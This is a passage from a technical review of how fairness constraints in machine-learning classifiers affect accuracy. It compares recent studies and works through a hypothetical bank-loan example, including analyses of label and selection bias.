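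Repeated runs matter because differences in accuracy are often small. If two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test records, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 point. Random starting weights and the split between training and test data add more variation. Post-processing can add some too. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, got different results from identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool that sets a threshold for each group and makes some decisions at random. The results became stable only with a fixed random seed.

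A fairness method should also do better than randomly altering a model's predictions, which is the baseline in Fairea, a benchmarking method that Hort and colleagues published in 2021. In a simple version, the bank would approve a random share p of applicants and leave its other decisions unchanged. Accuracy would then be 70.5 − 13p percent, and the gap would be 40(1 − p) points. Halving the gap this way would lower accuracy by 6.5 points and closing it by 13, compared with 1 and 3 points for the best group thresholds. A method that closed the gap at a loss of 10 points would beat the random rule but still lose more than three times as much accuracy as the best thresholds.

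### Costs in four recent studies

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, estimated each person's group from other features instead of using recorded groups. They removed the part of every feature that the estimate could predict, then trained a logistic regression with a penalty on the correlation between its predictions and the estimated group. On COMPAS, the equalized-odds gap fell from 24.2 to 13.0 points and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%. This 0.3-point loss is smaller than the standard deviation across their five random splits of the data, which was 0.4 points for the baseline and 1.0 for the penalised model.

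On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, but the penalised model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or twice as large. Lin and Booth also warn that they assess fairness relative to the estimated groups. Their COMPAS estimates ranked a random pair of people from different groups correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between the real groups may therefore have narrowed less than reported.

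Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, trained a small neural network on four datasets with penalty weights from 0 to 1. Their fairness term is the ratio between the groups' average predicted probabilities, where 1 means parity. As the weight increased, accuracy on Adult and MEPS, a US survey of medical care, stayed almost level at first and then fell more noticeably. On MEPS, it rose slightly before falling.

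The results on the German Credit data were erratic, although the range of penalty weights was extended to 2. If 300 of the dataset's 1,000 records were used for testing, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of a small change in the weight.

The next table compares these results with those of two other studies. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested penalties on photographs. Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer to models that had already been trained. The law-school task is to predict who will pass the bar exam.

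| Study | Data and method | Disparity, before and after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Booth | COMPAS, penalty | Equalized odds, 24.2 to 13.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Lin and Booth | Adult, penalty | Equalized odds, 4.6 to 2.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | COMPAS, penalty on all predictions | Ratio, about 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.5 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | COMPAS, penalty on true positives | Ratio, about 0.7 to 0.96 | 3.7 points |
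| Tan and colleagues | CelebA, GapReg penalty | Demographic parity, 32.8 to 24.1 points | 1.0 points |
| Tan and colleagues | CelebA, MCDP penalty | Demographic parity, 32.8 to 6.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Narla | Law school, thresholds on logistic regression | Demographic parity, 32.9 to 1.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Narla | Law school, thresholds on a random forest | Demographic parity, 33.6 to 1.2 points | 1.0 points |

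The rows can't be used to rank the methods because they use different measures and start from different gaps. The COMPAS results of Rahman and colleagues also need care because their baseline was 96.6% accurate, compared with 68.1% in Lin and Booth's study. A feature that gives away the outcome could explain the high figure. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* partly because earlier researchers had found leaked labels in the dataset.

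### Tuned baselines on photographs

For their benchmark, NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues compared a carefully tuned baseline with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. They searched separately for the best optimiser, learning rate and other settings in each case. The experiments took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, and the main results are averages over five runs.

To choose a baseline, the researchers found the highest accuracy that any ordinary model had reached for each group, then picked the model that came closest to both figures. For every other method, they looked for a version that was at least as accurate as this baseline for both groups. If there was none, they accepted one that was more accurate for the worse-off group but less accurate for the other. As a last resort, they accepted one that was less accurate for both.

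GapReg and MCDP add the disparity to the training loss, while RandAugment distorts the training images at random and has no fairness term. The numbers in brackets in the table are demographic-parity gaps in points. Results for the two medical datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, are in AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Baseline | RandAugment | GapReg | MCDP |
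|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair, by gender) | 86.6 (32.8) | 86.7 (32.6) | 85.6 (24.1) | 80.3 (6.9) |
| UTKFace (gender, by race) | 92.8 (5.5) | 93.2 (5.2) | 92.5 (4.7) | 92.5 (4.2) |
| FairFace (ethnicity, by gender) | 66.8 (2.4) | 68.4 (2.5) | 65.0 (2.5) | 66.1 (1.5) |
| Facet (visible face, by gender) | 67.6 (4.6) | 67.8 (4.1) | 67.0 (1.3) | 67.9 (1.5) |
| HAM10000 (malignancy, by age) | 88.4 (18.5) | 89.1 (15.3) | 85.0 (3.3) | 83.0 (0.4) |
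| Fitz17k (malignancy, by skin type) | 89.7 (5.5) | 91.3 (5.5) | 89.6 (3.6) | 91.7 (3.9) |
| Waterbirds (species, by background) | 85.6 (22.3) | 86.1 (22.8) | 86.5 (8.6) | 86.0 (19.3) |

GapReg narrowed the parity gap on six datasets and was 0.2 to 3.4 points less accurate than the baseline on six. On the test data, it never matched the baseline's accuracy for both groups at once. These figures don't show how much accuracy a model would lose at full parity, because Tan and colleagues selected each model for its accuracy in the two groups, not for its parity gap.

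The medical results may also understate the loss of accuracy. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so it would stay the same if the penalty pushed nearly everyone's score below the threshold without changing their order. The model would then have almost no gap between groups but would detect almost no cancers.

Tan and colleagues conclude that many fairness methods do not reliably outperform a well-tuned baseline. Their significance test is weak evidence for this because it compares average ranks over only seven datasets. With 13 methods ranked, the average ranks of two methods would have to be about seven places apart to differ significantly at the usual 5% level. The averages in the table are more informative. They show that penalties often narrow the gap they target, but that the loss of accuracy varies widely.

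RandAugment was the most consistent method. It raised accuracy on all seven datasets, and accuracy for each group was at least as high as the baseline on every one. The gains in parity are less clear, although Tan and colleagues describe them as consistent. The demographic-parity gap narrowed on five datasets, but by more than a point only on HAM10000, and the difference in accuracy between groups widened on five. Augmentation is an easy first step when training an image model, but it does not replace a penalty when a disparity must be reduced.

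Waterbirds seems to be an easier test than the others. It has no demographic groups, and its difficulty comes from a misleading link between a bird's species and the background of the photograph. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but they seldom did so on photographs of people. Tan and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such datasets to judge fairness methods.

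The study also tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images without training for the specific task. On UTKFace, Gemma 3 27B was right 97.3% of the time, with a 0.9-point gap in accuracy between groups. The tuned baseline was right 92.8% of the time, with a 2.3-point gap. On CelebA, Llama 4 Scout was less accurate than the baseline (83.7% against 86.6%) and had a larger gap (7.6 points against 6.8).

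Larger versions of a model were not consistently fairer. From the smallest to the largest version, the average accuracy gap across the datasets rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points for LLaVA 1.6 but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 points for Gemma 3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Earlier comparisons had found that results depend on the set-up. Friedler and colleagues compared fairness methods on several standard datasets in 2019, and Narla reports that their results varied with how they split the data into training and test sets. In 2023, Chen and colleagues evaluated 17 methods on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS. Han and colleagues introduced the Fair Fairness Benchmark in 2024. Tan and colleagues criticise that benchmark for covering mostly older methods and tuning them too little, and object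 to the fixed settings in ABCFair for a similar reason.

In October 2025, Simson and colleagues ran a much broader test on their corpus of 44 datasets. They combined the datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios. In each one, they trained a logistic regression and seven fairness methods with five random seeds, for a total of 5,440 models. A sizable share of the interventions changed the results meaningfully, usually by improving fairness but worsening prediction. But many changed a given score by no more than 0.01 in either direction.

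No method was consistently best. Adversarial training, a grid of penalty weights and a pre-processing method called Learning Fair Representations tended to rank well, but their rankings varied a lot between scenarios. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

The pre-processing and post-processing methods in the comparison used logistic regression, but adversarial training normally uses a neural network. Some of the differences from the baseline may therefore come from the type of model rather than the fairness method.

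### Programmes with limited places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four programmes that can each help only a fixed number of people or places. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail. San Jose needed to choose apartment buildings for safety inspections. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one state who were most likely to drop out. The fourth programme, which was hypothetical, would help 1,000 classroom projects on a crowdfunding site.

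The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of people selected who truly had the need or problem. They measured fairness by comparing recall (also called the true-positive rate), the share of each group's true cases that the programme reaches. They trained models on past data, chose a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall, and tested both on a later period. In Johnson County, the unadjusted models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The group cut-offs brought the ratio of the two recall rates close to 1.

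Precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In an initial test of many models on the Johnson County data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

The loss is so small partly because the number of places is fixed. Moving a place from someone in A with score s_A to someone in B with score s_B lowers the expected number of correct selections by s_A − s_B. People just above and just below a single cut-off have nearly the same score, so the first moves barely reduce this number. If a programme with 500 places moves 50 of them at an average score difference of 0.05, it can expect 2.5 fewer correct selections, a loss of 0.5 percentage points of precision.

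Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in two situations. When many places are available, the cut-offs fall further down the list, where true cases are sparser and closing the same recall gap takes bigger adjustments. Losses may also grow when the features predict need much less accurately for one group than for another. The team's results apply to group thresholds, not to penalties. They considered Zafar's penalty but found it poorly suited to choosing a fixed number of people.

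The researchers also tried using the best model for each group instead of one model for everyone. This did not improve precision, and it was less effective at closing recall gaps for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11% of the population. With so few people to choose a model on, the chosen model's measured performance was probably better than its true performance. When the researchers resampled the data to raise that share above 20%, the difference in effectiveness disappeared.

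### Post-processing the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt argued in 2023 that a developer should train the most accurate model available, ignoring fairness, and then choose a threshold for each group. Developers have often assumed instead that a model trained to be fair must be better than an ordinary model with adjusted thresholds. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* repeated this assumption in June 2026, on the grounds that in-processing optimises accuracy and fairness together.

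"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" identified two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually post-processed a model until its error rates were exactly equal across groups, then compared it with in-processing methods that left some disparity. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could appear better just because its underlying model was more accurate.

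Cruz and Hardt solved the second problem with a step they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and finds the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy with no fairness requirement. Suppose a fairness method produces a model with a 5-point gap and 79% accuracy, while an ordinary model post-processed to the same gap has 78%. If unprocessing raises the first model to 82% and the ordinary model's best is 80%, the first model has better scores. Post-processing those scores back to a 5-point gap must give at least 79% accuracy on the data used to set the thresholds, because the original thresholds are still an option.

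To compare methods at the same disparity, they wrote post-processing as a linear program. Each group has a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate, and its scores determine which pairs of rates are possible. The program chooses a pair for every group to minimise

(false-positive rate × share of negatives) + (1 − true-positive rate) × share of positives

where the rates in the formula are those for the whole population. No two groups may differ by more than r in either rate. Setting r to zero gives exact equalized odds, and removing the limit gives unprocessing.

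The experiment had five steps:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess every model on a validation set.
3. Pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring its disparity.
4. Post-process that single model at every limit r, in steps of 0.01.
5. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on a test set.

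Cruz and Hardt ran this comparison on the five census tasks, first with four racial groups and then with two, and once more on MEPS, training 11,000 models in total. In every case, the single post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Solving the linear program for post-processing usually took a few seconds, while the reductions method, Exp-Grad, took about ten times as long as ordinary training on two of the tasks.

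The theory of optimal fair classifiers predicts this result for any model whose scores are close to the true probabilities, which is probably the case for gradient-boosted decision trees on large tables of data. Researchers have constructed cases where post-processing does worse, but none of the 11,000 models was one of them.

Fairness methods may still be useful in training. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Two of these models used a pre-processing method that removes correlations with the group, and the third used a grid of penalty weights. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may have had an advantage in computing time or generalised better. A developer with enough computing power can include fairness methods in the search for accurate scores and then set the thresholds separately.

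The evidence covers only equalized odds and tabular data. In the NH-Fair tests on photographs, the post-processing method OxonFair did not dominate, but Tan and colleagues selected its settings for accuracy in each group, so this did not directly test the claim. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches on ACSIncome and on Brazilian exam data, training with a fairness method until the disparity fell below a set level and then post-processing the model. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

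Post-processing can also fail when it reuses the model's training data. Narla followed the standard examples for ThresholdOptimizer and chose thresholds on the same records used to train the models. This worked badly for random forests, which can fit their training records almost perfectly. On a small dataset of student grades, the forest's demographic-parity gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds chosen on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Cruz and Hardt avoided this by using a separate validation set.

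### When the model can't use the group

Cruz and Hardt's method doesn't help an employer or lender that can't use people's group membership at prediction time. Nearly all the post-processing methods in the overview in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates (2025)* have the same limitation.

In this situation, the comparison gives post-processing an unfair advantage, because methods such as Exp-Grad can do the harder task of working without the group. For the bank, doing without the group raises the accuracy loss from demographic parity from 3 points to 13. A penalised model that lost 8 points without using the groups would look worse than group thresholds, but it would be the better option for a bank that can't use them, if the other features made that result possible.

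A developer without the attribute can still use post-processing if they can estimate group membership well. Yang and colleagues turn the optimal attribute-blind rule into both an in-processing and a post-processing algorithm. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Cruz and Hardt in 2025 or 2026, or to have repeated their experiment on the same scale without the attribute. Developers who lack the attribute should test both approaches.

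### Why the reported costs differ

How much accuracy a model loses can depend on the fairness criterion, even when the data and the model stay the same. On COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues lost 0.5 points of accuracy when they brought the groups' average predictions close together and 3.7 points when they did so only among people who had reoffended. They found that accuracy usually fell more when the baseline was further from meeting the criterion, but here the baseline was further from meeting the first criterion, which had the smaller loss. The initial gap alone is therefore not enough to predict the loss.

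The size of the initial fairness gap still matters, because closing a small gap requires little loss of accuracy. When Cruz and Hardt compared only Black and white people, the most accurate models on the address and employment tasks had equalized-odds gaps below 1 point, so almost any method would appear to preserve accuracy. A fairness method can also widen a small gap. In Narla's study, four models started with a demographic-parity gap below 5 points, and ThresholdOptimizer widened the gap in three of them.

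The loss of accuracy also depends on whether the features that predict the outcome also reveal the group. Lin and Booth simulated this with three yes-or-no features, two of which were linked to the group. When the most important predictor was one of those two, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% as they varied the penalty. It stayed between about 18% and 25% when the most important predictor was unrelated to the group. In the second case, removing information about the group reduced accuracy much less because most of the useful information was in the unrelated feature.

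Simson and colleagues found a related pattern in real data when they trained models to predict how much each fairness method would change the equalized-odds gap on a given dataset. How well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute was important for every method, while differences in base rates were important for some and negligible for others.

Small samples can distort measurements of both accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt's confidence intervals were widest on MEPS, their smallest dataset. Narla's COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With these groups included, the demographic-parity gap for logistic regression appeared to grow from 54.5 to 71.4 points after post-processing, but it fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points among groups with at least 30 people.

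A change of objective probably explains much of the largest loss in the table of recent studies, 14.8 points on the law-school data. The baseline used the default threshold, which suits plain accuracy, but Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, however few people fail the exam. This lowers plain accuracy even without a fairness requirement. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require a baseline that also maximises balanced accuracy. The random forest's loss of only 1 point is also hard to interpret, because a forest that predicted a pass for nearly everyone would have a small gap and high accuracy too.

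The same change of objective had a large effect on predictions for loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Before post-processing, a gradient-boosting model predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers overall, and 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. Afterwards, the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, about twice the true default rate of 20%.

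## When accuracy is measured on biased data

The losses in the previous section nearly all come from comparing predictions with recorded labels. Some researchers object that this can measure the wrong thing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers often use fairness methods because they suspect that past decisions or data collection distorted the records.
2. The test labels usually come from the same records as the training labels, so they contain the same distortion.
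3. Agreement with distorted labels isn't accuracy.
4. A fairer model may disagree with the labels in the places where they are wrong. A measured loss of accuracy may then be no real loss, and could even be a gain.

Wick, Panda and Tristan made this argument in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They complained that researchers acknowledge biased labels when designing a method but forget them when evaluating it. If the records are distorted, the first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The last step depends on the true labels, which are usually unknown.

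Label bias, one of two main kinds of distortion, means that the recorded outcome differs from the true one in a way that depends on the group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so at any given risk score Black patients were sicker on average.

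Selection bias means that a dataset's records don't represent the population. To detect childcare-benefit fraud, the Dutch tax administration trained a system on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report people of other nationalities. Lenders also have a selection problem, because they only see whether the people they approved repaid.

### The loan example with wrong labels

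Suppose the bank's scores correctly predict the recorded labels. Group A's labels are correct, but staff recorded one in five of group B's repaid loans as defaults, perhaps because they were less patient with late payments in B. If these mistakes are unrelated to the borrowers' features, B's true chances of repaying are the scores divided by 0.8, so the scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3 become 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.375.

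| Rule | Approval gap | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 points | 70.5% | 71.4% |
| Also approve B at 0.45 | 20 points | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Also refuse A at 0.6 | 0 | 67.5% | 70.6% |

Measured on the biased labels, demographic parity appears to lower accuracy by 3 points, but the true loss is 0.8 points. Halving the gap appears to lower accuracy by 1 point but actually raises it by slightly more than 1 point. Full parity still isn't the most accurate choice, because it means refusing group A's applicants at 0.6, whose labels were correct.

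The effect is much larger if the two groups are in fact equally likely to repay. Suppose each group has 300 applicants with a 0.8 chance of repaying and 200 with a 0.2 chance, and staff recorded half of group B's repaid loans as defaults. B's better applicants then appear in the data to have a 0.4 chance, so the baseline model refuses everyone in B. A model trained for demographic parity approves the best 300 in each group.

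| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76% | 62% |
| Trained for parity | 70% | 80% |

Here a measured loss of 6 points is a true gain of 18.

### When a fairness constraint finds the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this kind of recovery happens. They ask whether the most accurate fair rule on the distorted data is also the most accurate rule on the true data. Their proof assumes that:

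- the best rule approves the same share of both groups
- it has the same error rate e in both, with errors equally likely for everyone
- the distortion affects only B, and depends on the label but not on other features
- there is unlimited data, and the model can use group membership or infer it

Let r be B's share of the population and f the share of B's positive labels recorded as negative. Some of B's records may also be missing, so let k₊ and k₋ be the shares of its positive and negative records that remain. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

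(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2f)k₊ − e·k₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₋ − e(1 − 2f)k₊] > 0

The fair rule with the lowest recorded error refuses everyone if the upper condition fails and approves everyone if the lower one fails. When B is at most a third of the population and e is below 25%, both conditions hold however large this distortion is. In the example with two similar groups, r is 0.5 and e is 0.2, so recovery fails only if staff recorded more than three-quarters of B's repaid loans as defaults.

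The constraint works by tying B's decisions to A's. A model that refuses everyone in B must also refuse everyone in A, which adds many errors because A's labels are correct. The best rule also still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased labels. Random flips remove the same fraction of B's repaid loans above and below the threshold, so the rule's true-positive rate stays at 85.7% in both groups.

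Equalized odds fails when labels are flipped. In the recorded data, the best rule has a false-positive rate of 27% in A and 50% in B, because many of B's good borrowers are recorded as defaulters. Training for equalized odds would therefore exclude that rule. If records are missing but no labels are flipped, equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample involves missing records. Flipping labels doesn't change anyone's features, so the best rule still approves 60% of each group and satisfies parity. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) gave conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best rule. When flipped labels are the only bias, their condition for ruling out a model that refuses everyone is the same as the one for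 equal opportunity.

If records are missing instead, forcing parity can reduce true accuracy. Suppose half of B's repaid loans are absent from the data and the remaining labels are correct. The best rule approves 60% of A's records but only 50% of B's. To reach parity at the lowest measured loss, the model also approves a fifth of the B applicants whose chance of repaying is 0.2. Among real applicants, it then approves 68% of B and 60% of A. Its true accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 80% for the baseline, which still finds the best rule here. Favier and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally. If selection hurt one group and not the other, the truly fair model usually has a gap in the biased sample, so forcing that gap to zero overcorrects.

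The most demanding assumption is that the groups are equally deserving. Blum and Stangl accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. The assumption fails in the original loan example, where equal opportunity would lower true accuracy from 71.4% to 70.9% even with one in five of B's repaid loans mislabelled. Sharma and Deshpande relax other assumptions, allowing the error rate to vary from person to person and the model to come from any class, but they still assume that the best rule is fair.

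### Accuracy in an ideal population

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, take the labels as correct and place the distortion in the features, which they suppose are noisier for the disadvantaged group. They measure how well the features separate good and bad outcomes by the Chernoff information,

C = −min log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u

where P₀ and P₁ are the feature distributions for the two outcomes and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. A larger C generally means a lower achievable error. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, and it uses an approximation to the error rates. Under those assumptions, the most accurate rules satisfy equal opportunity if C is the same in both groups. If C differs, equal opportunity makes the rule for at least one group less accurate.

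In their numerical example, people with good outcomes have exam scores centred on 4 in both groups. People with bad outcomes have scores centred on 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and every distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for A and 2.5 for B, which wrongly reject 2.3% of the people with good outcomes in A and 6.7% in B. Lowering B's cut-off to 2 equalises these rates but raises B's overall error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%.

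Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an ideal population in which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, B's bad candidates in that population score around 0, as A's do, and a cut-off of 2 gives an error of 2.3%. This is weak support for the claim that the loss isn't real. The ideal population isn't unique, as they acknowledge, and employers and banks have to deal with the people who actually apply. With a cut-off of 2, they would still accept 15.9% of B's bad candidates.

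Their result on extra data is more useful. A new feature improves separation exactly when it provides information about the outcome that the existing features don't. In the example, adding a second test whose averages differ by 1 point lowers B's best possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, instead define the ideal as a world in which the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. Equal base rates then follow from a moral judgement, which they justify by presuming that observed differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

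But those two causes have different consequences for a lender. If staff recorded repaid loans as defaults, the fairer model predicts actual repayment better. If past discrimination left people with less money and they default more often as a result, the labels are correct and the bank's losses are real. There may be good reasons to accept those losses, but "accuracy in a fair world" doesn't show that they are zero.

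### Tests with better labels or a different population

Wick and colleagues had no unbiased labels, so they simulated them. In a version of the COMPAS data, they made the true labels independent of the sensitive attribute and then distorted some of them. Fairer models were less accurate when measured on the distorted labels but more accurate when measured on the true ones. The simulation assumes the groups are equal, and Wick and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply where that assumption fails.

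They also found that most fairness methods failed under selection bias. The exception was a penalty on the squared difference in mean scores between groups, which they calculated on separate, unlabelled data without the selection bias. The penalty doesn't need labels because demographic parity doesn't depend on outcomes. A bank could therefore calculate it on all its recent applicants, including those it refused.

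Defrance and colleagues ran the first benchmark on real data with two sets of labels. Their dataset covers 856 school pupils. People guessed how each pupil would do at school, and the researchers trained models on these guesses, then scored them on both the guesses and the actual outcomes. They tested ten methods with five random seeds each:

- four that change the data (Data Repairer, Label Flipping, Prevalence Sampling and Learning Fair Representations)
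- five that change the training (two Fairret penalties, the Prejudice Remover penalty, an adversarial method called LAFTR, and Exp-Grad)
- one that sets group thresholds afterwards (Error Parity)

As fairness improved, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual outcomes. The ranking of the methods also reversed, and those with better trade-offs on the guesses did worse on the outcomes. If this holds elsewhere, ordinary benchmarks could lead developers to pick the wrong method.

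This is only one small dataset, though. Even if all 856 pupils were in the test set, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Defrance and colleagues assume that the outcomes are far less biased than the guesses, but accept that some bias probably remains. They also say that such datasets are rare and often small. They consider the census tasks free of label bias, though not of other biases, so this part of the objection applies less to the many results based on those tasks.

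Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) changed the population instead of the labels in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* They divided the COMPAS defendants into four groups by gender and race and used Exp-Grad to train logistic regression with either a loose or a tight limit on equalized odds. They tested both models on ordinary held-out data and on a version with equal numbers from each group, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

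| Limit in training | Accuracy, original mix | Accuracy, equal-sized groups |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Tight | 66.0% | 65.2% |

Under the tight limit, accuracy fell 0.8 points on the original mix and rose 1.8 on the balanced one. The Adult data had the same pattern. The original and balanced test sets both use recorded arrests as labels, so this experiment shows the effect of under-representing groups but not whether arrests are a fair measure of offending.

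Their theory also shows when such a constraint reduces accuracy. Suppose a baseline model has an error of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and equalising the errors brings both to 18%. The constrained model is more accurate overall only if the majority makes up less than 60% of the people it is used on. If that population has a similar mix to the training data, the constraint reduces accuracy, as it ordinarily does. Maity and colleagues also construct a case in which the constraint reduces accuracy even though the best rule for the target population is fair.

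### Many methods break down as bias grows

Even if the best constrained rule provably recovers from bias, a particular algorithm may not. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) added bias only to the training data in four standard datasets and one artificial one. They removed some of the disadvantaged group's positive and negative records in 100 combinations, and separately flipped between 0% and 90% of the group's positive labels. They repeated every setting five times and tested on the original labels.

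Many of the fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the damage increased. Plain logistic regression was relatively stable, and often fairer than those methods. Prejudice Remover, the mutual-information penalty, was so unstable on COMPAS that its results fell outside the plot. Exp-Grad and two reweighting methods held up best, but the version of Exp-Grad that keeps a single deterministic model was very unstable.

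Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn also prove a bound for one of the reweighting methods, but even with unlimited data and equal-sized subgroups, it allows a loss 16 times the best possible. The experiments are better evidence, though they treat the original labels as the truth. Favier and colleagues found in simulations that the same reweighting method did worse than expected under selection bias, the problem it should suit best. They suspect that the random forest they trained was less sensitive to the weights.

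### Checks with only one set of labels

A developer can start by working out how distorted the data would have to be to change the decision. In the loan example, approving B's applicants who score 0.45 raises true accuracy if their true chance of repaying is above 0.5, which requires that staff recorded more than 10% of B's repaid loans as defaults. Full parity would need 25%, which is impossible here because B's best applicants, who score 0.8, would then have a true chance of repaying above 1.

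The bank can test the 10% figure by auditing a random sample of B's recorded defaults. If more than about 11% of those loans were repaid, halving the gap improves accuracy. This again assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the borrowers' features. The bank should audit some of A's records too, since it may have been more lenient there.

Favier and colleagues offer consistency checks that need only the recorded data. One asks whether flipped labels could have produced the records from a population with equal base rates. For each group, the true base rate must lie between

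1 − P(negative) / (highest chance of a negative label for anyone in the group)

and

P(positive) / (highest chance of a positive label for anyone in the group)

For the bank, the true base rate could be anywhere from 51% to 83% in A and from 27% to 61% in B. The ranges overlap, so the base rates could be equal. But A's recorded rate of 66% is above the top of B's range, so for the rates to be equal, staff must have recorded some of A's defaults as repaid, in addition to any mistakes in B's records.

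If the developer believes that group membership should make no difference between people with the same features, another check is to score everyone twice, once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and plot one score against the other. The points should fall on a straight line if labels were flipped, while selection bias should make the odds from scoring people as members of one group a constant multiple of the odds from scoring them as members of the other.

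These checks can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one, because several distortions could produce the same records, and each may require different thresholds. The checks also need accurate probabilities. If each group has one applicant certain to repay and one certain to default, each range shrinks to the recorded base rate, and the overlap test fails whenever those rates differ.

Leininger and colleagues suggest testing data that has already been corrected for bias by training models on it with increasingly strong fairness constraints and checking whether accuracy still falls. In simulations and on US mortgage data, the trade-off disappeared after correction. But a correction that wrongly removed every link between group and outcome could also pass, so the test can show whether the correction achieved parity but not whether the new labels are true.

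Finally, a developer can repeat the stress test by Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn on their own data by damaging a copy of the training set by plausible amounts, retraining each candidate method on it, and scoring the results on the undamaged labels. A method that performs much worse when another 10% of B's positive labels are flipped is a poor choice for records that may already contain such mistakes.

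## Checking which groups gain or lose, and whether the result holds on new data

Overall accuracy and the approval gap don't show who lost a loan. The bank's most accurate parity rule is 67.5% accurate and has no gap in approvals, but it approves 100 more people in group B and 100 fewer in group A than the baseline does. The bank can expect 45 of the 100 new borrowers in B to repay and 55 to default. Of the 100 people it now refuses in A, 60 would have repaid and 40 would have defaulted.

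The bank could also close the gap without lending to anyone new, by cutting A's approval rate from 80% to 40%. It would refuse the 100 applicants at 0.6 and 100 of the 300 at 0.8. Of those 200 people, 140 would have repaid. Or it could keep A's rate at 80% and raise B's to match, by approving everyone at 0.45 and half of the applicants at 0.3.

| Rule | Approved, A | Approved, B | Repaid loans | Defaults | Accuracy |
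|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 200 | 440 | 160 | 70.5% |
| Most accurate parity rule | 300 | 300 | 425 | 175 | 67.5% |
| Parity by refusals in A only | 200 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 62.5% |
| Parity by approvals in B only | 400 | 400 | 515 | 285 | 65.5% |

The last three rules all have a gap of zero, but one of them approves twice as many people as another.

### Levelling down and the no-harm criterion

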